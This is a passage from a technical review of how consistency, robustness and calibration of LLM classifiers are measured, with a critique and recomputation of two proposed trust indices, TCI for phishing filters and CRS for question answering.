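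Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the many parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation for LLM text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. The lab also ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After it rewrote the software to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

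This is good evidence that batch size was the cause in that test. Atil and colleagues similarly got the same answers every time when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. The type and number of GPUs can also change, and Yuan and colleagues varied these along with batch size, for 12 set-ups in all. Across these set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with a 32-bit format.

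Users of commercial models usually cannot apply either remedy, and both have drawbacks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a performance overhead of about 34% for fully repeatable replies in SGLang, a program for running LLMs. Many models also let users fix a seed, the starting point for the random choice of tokens. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this makes the random choices repeatable but does not address batch effects.

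Consistency also depends on the length of the reply. Once one token differs between runs, everything after it can differ, and Atil and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers matched less often when they were longer. A classifier that replies with only a label has fewer chances to diverge than one that writes out its reasoning first.

Setting the temperature to zero improves consistency more for some models than for others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested LLMs that grade other models' answers. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), where models label features of language, the kappa between runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro was about 0.77 to 0.80 at both temperatures.

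### Agreement across rewordings

The share of labels that change when a researcher alters the text or the prompt is the flip rate.

With many rewordings, there is more to measure than whether a label changed. The sensitivity that Errica and colleagues define depends on how evenly a text's labels are split. They had LLMs rewrite the description of the task, which gave 30 versions including the original, and ran every text with every version at temperature zero. For one text, sensitivity is the normalised entropy of its labels:

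sensitivity = −(sum over all labels of p × ln p) / ln C

Here p is the share of rewordings that give a particular label, C is the number of possible labels, and a label that never occurs adds nothing. Sensitivity is 0 if every rewording gives the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Overall sensitivity is the average over all texts.

Suppose a model labels an email "phishing" with 27 of the 30 rewordings and "safe" with the other 3. The email's sensitivity is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) / ln 2 = 0.47. The value is this high, even though 90% of the labels agree, because entropy rises steeply at first. A single different label in 30 already gives 0.21. Sensitivity also depends on the number of possible labels. With six possible labels, the same split of 27 to 3 gives 0.18, so sensitivities are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of labels.

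The formula does not use the correct label, so sensitivity is 0.47 whether the 27 matching labels are right or wrong. Sensitivity is therefore useful for finding problems in unlabelled texts. Errica and colleagues noticed that the most sensitive items in one set were all questions about dates. Adding one sentence to the prompt about how to label dates made most of them much more stable.

Their other measure, which this section will call class consistency, compares two texts that belong to the same true class. For each text, the researcher works out the share of rewordings that give each label. The total variation distance between the two texts is half the sum of the differences between these shares, and class consistency is 1 minus that distance:

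class consistency = 1 − ½ × (sum over all labels of |p − q|)

Here p and q are the shares for the same label in the two texts. Suppose one phishing email gets the right label with 90% of rewordings and another with 60%. The shares differ by 0.3 for both "phishing" and "safe", so the distance is 0.3 and class consistency is 0.7. The researchers average this over all pairs of texts in a class.

If rewording never changes any label, class consistency depends only on how many texts in the class get each label. With two labels and 90% of a class labelled correctly, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and it would be the same with 90% labelled wrongly. Despite its name, then, it does not measure whether a classifier repeats its labels. It is most useful for diagnosing the cause of high sensitivity. High class consistency suggests that the same rewordings cause the same mistakes throughout a class, which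 a better prompt might fix. If class consistency is low, the fault may lie with the classifier.

### Accuracy drop and retained ratio

There are two common ways to measure robustness. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original inputs minus the accuracy on the changed ones. The retained ratio is the accuracy on the changed inputs divided by the accuracy on the originals. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio and cap it at 1:

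retained ratio = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

| | Original accuracy | After rewording | Drop | Retained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 81% | 14 points | 0.85 |
| Classifier B | 95% | 93% | 2 points | 0.98 |
| A weaker classifier | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. The weaker classifier drops by 10 points, compared with 14 for A, but its ratio is slightly lower because it loses a larger share of its original accuracy (10 points from 60%, compared with 14 from 95%). Neither measure shows that the weaker classifier's accuracy was poor to begin with.

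Capping the ratio at 1 can make a classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose rewording has no real effect on a classifier that is right 80% of the time, but by chance its measured accuracy on the reworded texts is equally likely to be 76% or 84%. The ratio is then either 0.95 or 1.05, and the cap lowers 1.05 to 1. The average is 0.975, which looks like a small loss of accuracy even though there is none. The effect is larger on small tests, because chance differences are larger.

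When each text has several changed versions, the researcher can average the classifier's results over them or count a text as correct only if the classifier gets every version right. HELM used the second, worst-case approach. Adding versions can lower this score but never raise it, so a fair comparison requires the same number of versions for every classifier.

### Kinds of perturbation

Robustness is always robustness to something. A filter that copes well with typos may do badly when someone rewrites the prompt.

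| Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typo | "Verify your acount" |
| Look-alike character | A Greek letter in place of a similar Latin one |
| Paraphrase | "Confirm your login details" for "Verify your account" |
| Changed prompt format | The labels in a different order, or six texts in one prompt |
| Adversarial word substitution | Synonyms that someone picks because they change the label |

Seemingly minor changes to the prompt format can change a model's labels. Reiter and colleagues had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets as offensive or not, and separately as hate speech or not, using 12 versions of the task. Presenting tweets in groups of six instead of one at a time lowered the share that models labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Requesting confidence scores to measure calibration may therefore also change the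 labels.

In adversarial substitution, an attacker tries one synonym after another until the classifier's label changes. This tests whether such a wording exists and how easy it is to find, whereas random typos and ordinary paraphrases show how much accuracy the classifier loses in normal use. The result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Adversarial substitution may be the more relevant test for a phishing filter, since the people who write phishing emails want to get past the filter. Ye and colleagues call all of their changes "attacks", but they pick the words and characters at random. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study.

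### When changed labels cancel out

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 emails and gets 900 right. After someone rewords the emails, 40 of the right labels become wrong and 38 of the wrong ones become right.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 38 | 62 | 100 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.8%, a drop of 0.2 percentage points, and the retained ratio is 0.998. But 78 emails have a different label, so the flip rate is 7.8%. The classifier is therefore very robust as measured by accuracy, but clearly inconsistent as measured by flip rate. The drop in accuracy could easily be chance. If each of the 78 changes were equally likely to help or to hurt, the number that helped and the number that hurt would typically differ by about nine, and here they differ by two.

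With two labels, the drop in accuracy can never be larger than the flip rate, because every right answer that becomes wrong is a changed label. But a flip rate of 7.8% could go with a drop of 7.8 points, no drop, or even a gain. With more than two labels, some texts can also move from one wrong label to another, which adds to the flip rate without affecting accuracy.

Ye and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tested ChatGPT on 39,253 questions. Inserting stray characters raised the error rate only from 40.19% to 41.63%, but 27.45% of the answers changed. Some of those answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the questions without stray characters.

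### Checking that the correct label is still correct

A robustness test relies on the correct label staying the same when the text is changed, but the change can alter what the text means. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a passage begins with George Washington's death in 1799. After random word replacement it begins "George cook up cook up 1982 1799", and anyone would struggle to answer a question about it. A drop in accuracy on such texts partly measures how much information the change destroyed.

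A paraphrase can change the correct label in a way that is easy to miss. If a rewrite of a phishing email leaves out the request for a password, the new email may be harmless. Suppose this happens to 30 of 1,000 emails and the test keeps the original labels. A perfect classifier would correctly change its label for all 30, but these would be counted as errors, lowering its measured accuracy by 3 percentage points. A classifier that ignored the change would score higher on those emails.

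Researchers often have another LLM write the paraphrases, as Errica and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues did. It is sensible to tell the model to keep the meaning, but the paraphrase may still change it. The most direct check is to have people label the paraphrases without seeing the originals, and then drop any paraphrase whose correct label has changed. If there are too many to check, a random sample gives an estimate of how often the label changes. An LLM can do this check more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

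### Subtracting the effect of repetition

Some labels change when a classifier labels the same emails again, even without any rewording. The percentage that change is the repetition baseline. If 7.8% of labels change after rewording and the baseline is 5%, rewording explains only about 2.8 percentage points. Without the baseline, a classifier that varies a lot between runs will seem sensitive to wording even if wording has no effect on it.

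A more careful baseline also includes repeated runs of the reworded texts. Suppose a classifier labels an email "phishing" on 90% of runs with the original wording and on 60% of runs with a new one:

- Two runs of the original disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.
- Two runs of the reworded email disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.
- A run of the original and a run of the reworded email disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time.

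The two repetition figures average 33%. Subtracting this from the 42% disagreement between wordings leaves 9% for the effect of the wording. With two labels, this remainder always equals the squared difference between the probabilities of a given label under the two wordings, here (0.9 − 0.6)². It is zero exactly when rewording doesn't change how often the classifier gives each label. Subtracting only the 18% would have left 24%, most of which arises because labels vary more from run to run under the new wording.

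Another approach is to run each version of the task several times and compare the most common labels, which removes much of the random variation. Reiter and colleagues did this with three runs at a temperature of 1. Repeated runs of the same model and task version had a median kappa of 0.91, while the most common labels from different versions had a median kappa of 0.76. The two figures come from slightly different kinds of kappa, so the difference between them is only approximate. But if random variation were the only cause of disagreement, taking the most common label should have made the second figure higher than the first.

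The baseline can differ greatly between models. Six of the seven LLMs in that study had an average kappa above 0.79 across repeated runs, while Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the version of the task. Using a single baseline for all seven would have made Llama 3.1 8B look far more sensitive to the task design than it was, so each model needs its own baseline.

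## What trust indices have been proposed, and do their results hold up?

A trust index combines several measurements of reliability into one score. Ganiuly and Smaiyl proposed the Trustworthiness Calibration Index (TCI) for phishing filters in November 2025. In *Beyond Hallucinations* (2026), Salla, Saravanan and Kota proposed the Composite Reliability Score (CRS) and tested it on question answering.

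Both groups conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to reliability. They may be right, but their indices are weak evidence for it. Several published scores do not follow from the published formulas. The TCI ranks its three models in the same order as accuracy does, and Salla and colleagues do not report their models' accuracy.

### The Trustworthiness Calibration Index

Ganiuly and Smaiyl tested GPT-4, LLaMA-3-8B and DeBERTa on five collections of emails: SecureMail 2025, Phishing Validation 2024, CSDMC2010, Enron-Spam and Nazario. They gathered SecureMail 2025 themselves, and two people independently labelled each of its emails, with a kappa of 0.91. Before testing, they converted all text to lower case, reduced words to their dictionary forms, and replaced links and email addresses with placeholders. A real filter would have more information, such as a suspicious web address.

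They ran each model five times on each collection and took three measurements:

- ECE, with ten bins, after temperature scaling
- Var(F1), the variance of F1 over the five runs, divided by the mean F1
- R, the share of emails that keep their label after a program swaps some words for synonyms and changes the punctuation

The paraphrases had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The index subtracts a weighted sum of the three problems from 1:

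TCI = 1 − [0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × Var(F1) + 0.3 × (1 − R)]

The researchers also calculated each model's cross-dataset stability (CDS) to see whether its TCI depends on the type of email. CDS is 1 minus the average distance between the model's TCI on each collection and its mean TCI over all five. It measures only how consistent TCI is across collections, so a classifier with a poor TCI of 0.50 on every collection would have a perfect CDS of 1.

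| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Var(F1) | R | Published TCI | TCI from the formula | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.955 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.88 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.992 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.938 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.84 | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.986 |

### Errors in the TCI results

For GPT-4, the formula gives 1 − (0.015 + 0.002 + 0.027) = 0.956. The published value is 0.954, and rounding in the three measurements could explain the difference. But rounding can shift the result by only a little over 0.002, so it cannot explain the gaps of 0.003 for LLaMA and 0.010 for DeBERTa. Averaging over the five collections cannot explain them either, because the formula only adds and multiplies by constants, so the average of the five TCIs equals the TCI of the average measurements.

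Recomputing the scores doesn't change the ranking, but it changes the gaps between models. GPT-4's lead over DeBERTa grows from the published 0.017 to 0.029.

The published variance figure for GPT-4, 0.010, is impossible under the stated formula, which divides the variance in F1 by the mean. GPT-4's mean F1 over five runs is 0.961, and no run can score above 1, so the variance is largest when four runs score 1 and the fifth scores 0.805. The formula then gives its maximum, 0.0079. Calculating this maximum separately for each collection and averaging the results lowers it to 0.0074.

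The variances reported for LLaMA and DeBERTa are possible, but only if F1 had a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points between runs. Perhaps all three figures are standard deviations, in which case GPT-4's F1 varied by a plausible one point. Its variance term would then be about 0.0001, and consistency between runs would have almost no effect on the index. But this would not explain the published scores. Without the variance term, GPT-4's TCI is 0.958 and DeBERTa's is about 0.93, and neither matches its published score.

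Var(F1) may also measure different things for different models. The researchers changed the random seed in each of the five runs and, for prompts with examples, the order of the examples. GPT-4's prompt had no examples. For a fine-tuned model such as DeBERTa, a new seed usually means retraining it. Var(F1) could therefore reflect variation between replies for GPT-4 but variation between rounds of training for DeBERTa.

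R has a different problem because it may count label changes that the rewording didn't cause. Ganiuly and Smaiyl repeated the paraphrase test at several levels of similarity. At 0.8, the heaviest rewording, GPT-4 kept its label for 84% of emails, LLaMA for 79% and DeBERTa for 75%. At 1.0, the text should be almost unchanged, but GPT-4 still changed its label for 7% of emails. That is close to a repetition baseline, the share of labels that would change if the model classified the same text again. In the main test, 9% of GPT-4's labels changed, so the rewording may explain only about two of those nine percentage points.

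Even the 7% figure is suspicious, because GPT-4 was wrong on only 3.4% of the emails. If it was equally accurate on the almost unchanged versions, at most 6.8% of its labels could change, and only if it corrected every mistake and made as many new ones. So either tiny changes to the text reduced its accuracy, its mistakes were almost completely random, or the 7% figure is wrong.

The F1 scores for the separate collections are also inconsistent with the overall ones. GPT-4 leads DeBERTa by at least 3.9 percentage points on every collection, but by only 2.9 points overall (0.961 against 0.932). Giving some collections more weight can't explain this, because a weighted average of the leads can't be smaller than the smallest lead. DeBERTa's overall score appears to be about one point too high, since its five collection scores average 0.923.

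### The TCI and accuracy

The TCI ranks the models in the same order as accuracy. The correlation between the two is 0.999, but three models are too few for it to mean much.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl nevertheless claim in their abstract that a statistical analysis confirms that reliability is independent of accuracy. Their method includes 95% confidence intervals and pairwise comparisons of the models from 1,000 resamples, but they publish no intervals or test results. The comparisons could show that one model's TCI is reliably higher than another's, but not that the TCI is independent of accuracy, because that is a claim about how the two vary together. They also give no test-set sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the small difference in ECE between GPT-4 and LLaMA is noise.

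The one reversal is in CDS, where LLaMA has 0.992 and GPT-4 has 0.991. The researchers take this as a sign that LLaMA behaves more predictably across different kinds of email, and suggest that its simpler architecture may be the reason. A difference of 0.001 between averages over five collections is very little to base this on. The reversal can also be found from F1 alone, without a trust index. Across the five collections, LLaMA's F1 differs from its mean by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and GPT-4's by 0.8.

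Nothing in the formula forces the TCI to agree with accuracy. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest model had the best ECE and the worst Brier score, which mostly follows accuracy:

| Llama-2 model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
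| 7B | 0.013 | 0.220 |
| 13B | 0.055 | 0.190 |
| 70B | 0.110 | 0.170 |

If the three models were equal in Var(F1) and R, the smallest would have the highest TCI. It would lead the largest by 0.5 × 0.097, or about 0.05, which is more than GPT-4's lead over DeBERTa. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the largest model had both the best ECE and the best Brier score. Ranking models by TCI could therefore give a different order from ranking them by accuracy on some tasks, but it doesn't in the phishing results.

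A later phishing study with no index found the same agreement. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, compared three LLMs with Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision and a confidence instead of text, on 1,500 emails:

| System | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.201 | 0.183 |
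| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.232 | 0.218 |

These ECEs are roughly four to seven times those in the TCI study. Several differences could explain this. Malik and colleagues did not correct the confidence values, and they gave the models only a summary of each email, such as its sender, subject line and number of spelling errors. They also calculated ECE from the probability of phishing instead of the confidence in the chosen label. They ran each system once and warn that Jev's small lead over Nemotron in ECE may not be stable.

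Other researchers can't yet settle the problems with the TCI by repeating the calculation, because Ganiuly and Smaiyl wrote that they would release their code, data splits and processed emails but gave no link. *ConformalGuard* (2026), another study of phishing classifiers, uses only public collections, including Nazario and Enron-Spam, and provides its scripts, data splits and model scores. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle email, cites the TCI paper, but no other group appears to have replicated the TCI or published a reply.

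### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla and colleagues tested ten open models on five question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions, SQuAD 2.0, MedQA and ARC). None of these is a classification task, although MedQA and ARC come close because they are multiple-choice. The CRS has three components, each designed to run from 0 to 1.

The calibration component compares a model's ECE with the worst ECE among the ten models:

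C = 1 − ECE / largest ECE

The worst model therefore always gets 0, however small its error.

Robustness (R) is the retained ratio, the share of a model's original accuracy that remains when the questions change. The researchers changed the questions in three ways. They swapped characters in 5% of the tokens, translated the questions into German and back, and used TextFooler, a program that searches for synonyms that make a model fail. Unlike R in the TCI, this R uses the correct answers.

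The third component, which they call uncertainty, measures discrimination:

U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

This turns a chance-level AUROC into 0. The researchers measured how much a model's probabilities varied, rather than using its stated confidence. They measured this variation either when they randomly switched off parts of the network or between three versions of the model trained with different random seeds. They kept whichever method gave the higher AUROC, which was the comparison between versions for all ten models. Training three versions of the largest models would be very expensive, and the paper does not explain where these versions came from.

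The CRS is the average of C, R and U. Salla and colleagues rate a score of 0.8 or more as high reliability, suitable for use with minimal supervision. They rate scores from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate and lower scores as unsuitable for safety-critical work.

| Model | C | R | U | Published CRS | Average of C, R and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
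| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

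### Errors in the CRS results

Seven of the ten published scores are correct averages, but the bottom three are too high. LLaMA-3-7B should have 0.38 instead of 0.57, and Falcon-7B should have 0.31 instead of 0.52. Mistral-7B should have 0.58 instead of 0.63, which moves it from the moderate group to the lowest one. These corrections don't change the order of the models, but they put the two lowest-ranked models much further behind the rest.

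The components also contain errors. Falcon-7B has the largest ECE, 0.062, and Mistral-8x22B has half that, 0.031. Mistral-8x22B's C should therefore be 0.50, but the published value is 0.91. Every published C except Falcon-7B's, which is zero, is between 1.8 and 2 times the value the formula gives.

The researchers' use of already corrected confidence values in the CRS, which they mention, doesn't explain the difference. The better of their two corrections reduced Mistral-8x22B's ECE to 0.025, which would make its C about 0.60. Falcon-7B's corrected ECE was 0.052, so its C would no longer be exactly 0 if the largest uncorrected ECE stayed in the formula. The published values look more like they came from a different formula that stretches the scores so that the best model comes close to 1.

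The uncertainty values also differ from their formula, mostly by less. The largest gap is for DeepSeek R1, whose AUROC of 0.878 should give 0.76, not 0.63. Applying both formulas to the published ECE and AUROC, and keeping R as published, gives these scores:

| Model | ECE | C from ECE | AUROC | U from AUROC | Recomputed CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.031 | 0.50 | 0.882 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
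| DeepSeek R1 | 0.032 | 0.48 | 0.878 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 | 0.47 | 0.872 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.868 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.852 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.038 | 0.39 | 0.852 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.830 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.810 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.740 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
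| Falcon-7B | 0.062 | 0.00 | 0.716 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

No model now reaches the high group, and five of the ten are in the lowest, up from two in the published results. Anyone who used the published groups to decide which model needs supervision could choose wrongly.

The ranking barely changes, except that DeepSeek R1 overtakes Qwen3 and MiniMax overtakes Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3's lead was already fragile. Salla and colleagues report that the top three stay in the same order when calibration gets half the weight, but the scores calculated from their own components with that weighting are 0.783 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.780 for Qwen3. They also say that a difference as small as 0.75 versus 0.76 is not meaningful.

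ECE, AUROC and R rank the ten models in nearly the same order. The only disagreements and ties involve MiniMax, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2, in the middle of the table. This agreement undermines the paper's argument for an index, which is that single measures often lead to conflicting conclusions. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-7B have robustness scores of 0.65 and 0.54, a larger gap than the one between the most robust model and Gemma 2, the sixth, yet the researchers use them as an example of models that are similarly robust but differ in calibration and uncertainty.

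The paper by Salla and colleagues has no table of accuracy on the original questions, so readers can't check whether its CRS ranking differs from a ranking by accuracy. It says LLaMA-3-7B has strong accuracy but poor calibration, without giving the accuracy figure.

The accuracies are missing, and the robustness scores (R) are hard to reconcile with the losses described in the text. Mistral-8x22B and DeepSeek R1 reportedly lost 6–7% when the questions changed. If this means percentage points, R values of 0.78 and 0.76 imply that they answered only about 25–32% of the original questions correctly. If it means a share of the original accuracy, R should be about 0.93. Similarly, LLaMA-3-7B's R of 0.54 means that it lost 46% of its accuracy, which would be a drop of 32 points from a starting accuracy of 70%, but the text mentions only a drop of more than 10%.

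### What the two studies still contribute

Both groups published the measurements behind their indices, and those measurements remain useful even where the index totals are wrong. In the phishing study, GPT-4's accuracy is 2.8 percentage points higher than DeBERTa's, and its R is 7 points higher. Accuracy and R rank the models the same way, but R suggests a larger practical difference. DeBERTa gave about one in six emails a different label after light paraphrasing.

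With two possible labels, R also sets a minimum for how much accuracy a model lost. DeBERTa changed 16% of its labels but had misclassified 6.2% of the original emails. So at most 6.2% of the emails went from wrong to right, and at least 9.8% went from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell by at least the difference, 3.6 percentage points.

| Model | Minimum drop in accuracy, main test | Minimum drop, similarity of 0.8 |
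|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.2 points | 9.2 points |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.0 points | 12.0 points |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 3.6 points | 12.6 points |

If the published figures are right, even the strongest of these models loses a lot of accuracy when someone rewords emails heavily. Some of the loss may come from paraphrases whose original label is no longer correct, and Ganiuly and Smaiyl do not report having people check them. Attackers can reword their emails as often as they like, so this result matters more for a phishing filter than the difference between TCIs of 0.954 and 0.948.

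In the CRS study, ECE varied only from 0.031 to 0.062 across models, while AUROC varied from 0.716 to 0.882, so the models differed in how well their uncertainty predicted their mistakes. Salla and colleagues also corrected the confidence of six models in two ways, with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. Isotonic regression reduced ECE more for all six. For LLaMA-3-7B, for example, ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.050 with temperature scaling and to 0.046 with isotonic regression. Neither correction changed the order of the six models, except that Qwen3 tied with Mistral-8x22B, so the differences in their calibration were not just a general overconfidence that one adjustment could remove.

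### Other scores from 2026

The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues includes an overall reliability score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency covers whether an agent succeeds each time, takes similar steps and uses similar resources. Only the first of these applies to a classifier that just returns a label. The researchers leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially.

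They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. If two agents were perfectly calibrated, one that always gave a confidence of 60% would have a predictability of 0.76, and one that always gave 90% would have 0.91. That difference alone would put the more accurate agent 0.05 ahead in the overall score.

Subramani and colleagues propose a narrower score, EURO, for how useful a model's confidence is in deciding which answers to trust. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.9, and accepts only answers with higher confidence. Accepting a right answer earns 1 minus the threshold, and rejecting a wrong one earns the threshold, so a high threshold gives more credit for rejecting wrong answers than for accepting right ones. EURO is the total earned as a share of what the user would earn by accepting every right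 answer and rejecting every wrong one.

For the two invented mail filters that were both right on 95 of 100 emails, a threshold of 0.9 gives these results:

- Filter A accepts 88 right answers and rejects 3 wrong ones, earning 88 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 11.5.
- Filter B accepts 57 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, earning 57 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.5.
- A perfect choice would earn 95 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 14.

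EURO is therefore 0.82 for A and 0.54 for B. Unlike the TCI, it combines calibration and discrimination in a way that reflects a real decision. Subramani and colleagues designed it to compare different sources of confidence for the same model's answers, and it is less suitable for comparing models of different accuracy. If a model is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5, its average EURO over all thresholds is 0.75. If a model is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, the average is about 0.90, although neither model's confidence helps to find its mistakes.

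*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a weighted score for deciding whether to release an LLM application. One of the applications it covers routes support tickets, which is a classification task. The weights depend on whether the user cares most about cost, risk or service levels. The score includes how often the system completes its task, so it isn't meant to be independent of accuracy. A system that breaks a policy fails regardless of its score.

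A checklist applies the same idea to every property. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluates five classifiers that predict kidney disease, which are not language models, but the method would work for LLM classifiers too. On each of eight criteria, a classifier gets 2 points for passing, 1 for a marginal result and 0 for failing. No classifier passed overall, and the totals ranged from 2 to 4 out of 16. All five failed on calibration and discrimination when the researchers tested them on patients from a different source. A weighted average would still have ranked one of them first, which could make it seem ready to use.

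*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports each measure separately instead of using an index. It studies models that, like Jev, return a decision rather than text. In one test on sentence pairs, typos changed 17% of the labels from the smallest model but 5% of those from one of the larger ones. In another test, typos changed 27% of labels and lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. ECE rose by 0.069 with one answer format and fell by 0.014 with another, though the fall could be due to chance. An index that combined these changes into one number would not have shown whether the typos had damaged the labels, the confidence or both.

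## How far does a ranking depend on the way the index is built?

Building an index requires putting the measurements on a common scale, weighting them, and choosing a rule for combining them. These choices can determine which of two classifiers ranks higher when each is better on some measurements, but no reasonable choices would rank a classifier below one that it beats on every measurement.

Most of the examples below use two invented classifiers, X and Y:

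| | ECE | Labels that change after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 0.02 | 12% |
| Classifier Y | 0.06 | 4% |

### Scaling

If an index scores calibration as 1 − ECE, a model with an ECE of 0.062 gets 0.938, which is barely a penalty. Under the CRS formula from Salla and colleagues, which divides by the worst ECE, Falcon-7B scores 0 for the same error. The scores also change when a worse model joins the comparison:

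| Model | ECE | 1 − ECE | 1 − ECE / worst ECE | The same, after a model with an ECE of 0.124 joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.956 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

This matters for the CRS because its groups have fixed limits at 0.6 and 0.8. Replacing the stated formula with 1 − ECE, with everything else unchanged, raises the number of models in the high group from none to three and cuts the number in the lowest group from five to none. Falcon-7B rises from 0.31 to 0.63, which moves it from unsuitable for safety-critical work to suitable with human oversight. Adding the new model in the last column would also lift three of the five lowest models into the moderate group without any change in those models.

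Salla and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the worst ECE can exaggerate small gaps. Correcting the confidence values first does little to reduce the problem, contrary to their argument, because a correction that shrinks every ECE by the same proportion leaves the scores unchanged. With the corrected ECEs for all the models, Mistral-8x22B would score 0.52 instead of 0.50.

A newcomer can also reverse the order of two other models. Suppose an index divides both of the measurements for X and Y by the worst value in the comparison, subtracts each result from 1, and averages the two:

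| Models in the comparison | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| X, Y and a model with an ECE of 0.30 and 12% changed labels | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| X, Y and a model with an ECE of 0.06 and 40% changed labels | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Adding the badly calibrated classifier makes the difference in calibration between X and Y look small, so their order depends mainly on consistency and Y ranks above X. Adding the inconsistent classifier instead shrinks the apparent difference in consistency, which puts X above Y.

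The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a guide for people who rank countries, describes several other scales. Min-max scaling gives the best entry 1 and the worst 0. Standardisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Both depend on which entries are compared, so neither solves this problem. The builder could solve it by setting a fixed reference in advance, such as a score of 0 for any ECE of 0.25 or more. The 0.25 threshold would still be a judgement, but it wouldn't change when someone adds a model. The TCI uses raw measurements, so its scores don't depend on the other models either.

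### Ranks instead of scores

Some benchmarks avoid scaling by ranking the models on each measurement and averaging the ranks. This discards the size of the gaps between models, and adding a model can still change the order of the others. An example in the OECD handbook ranks four countries on seven indicators, and removing the country in last place reverses the order of the other three.

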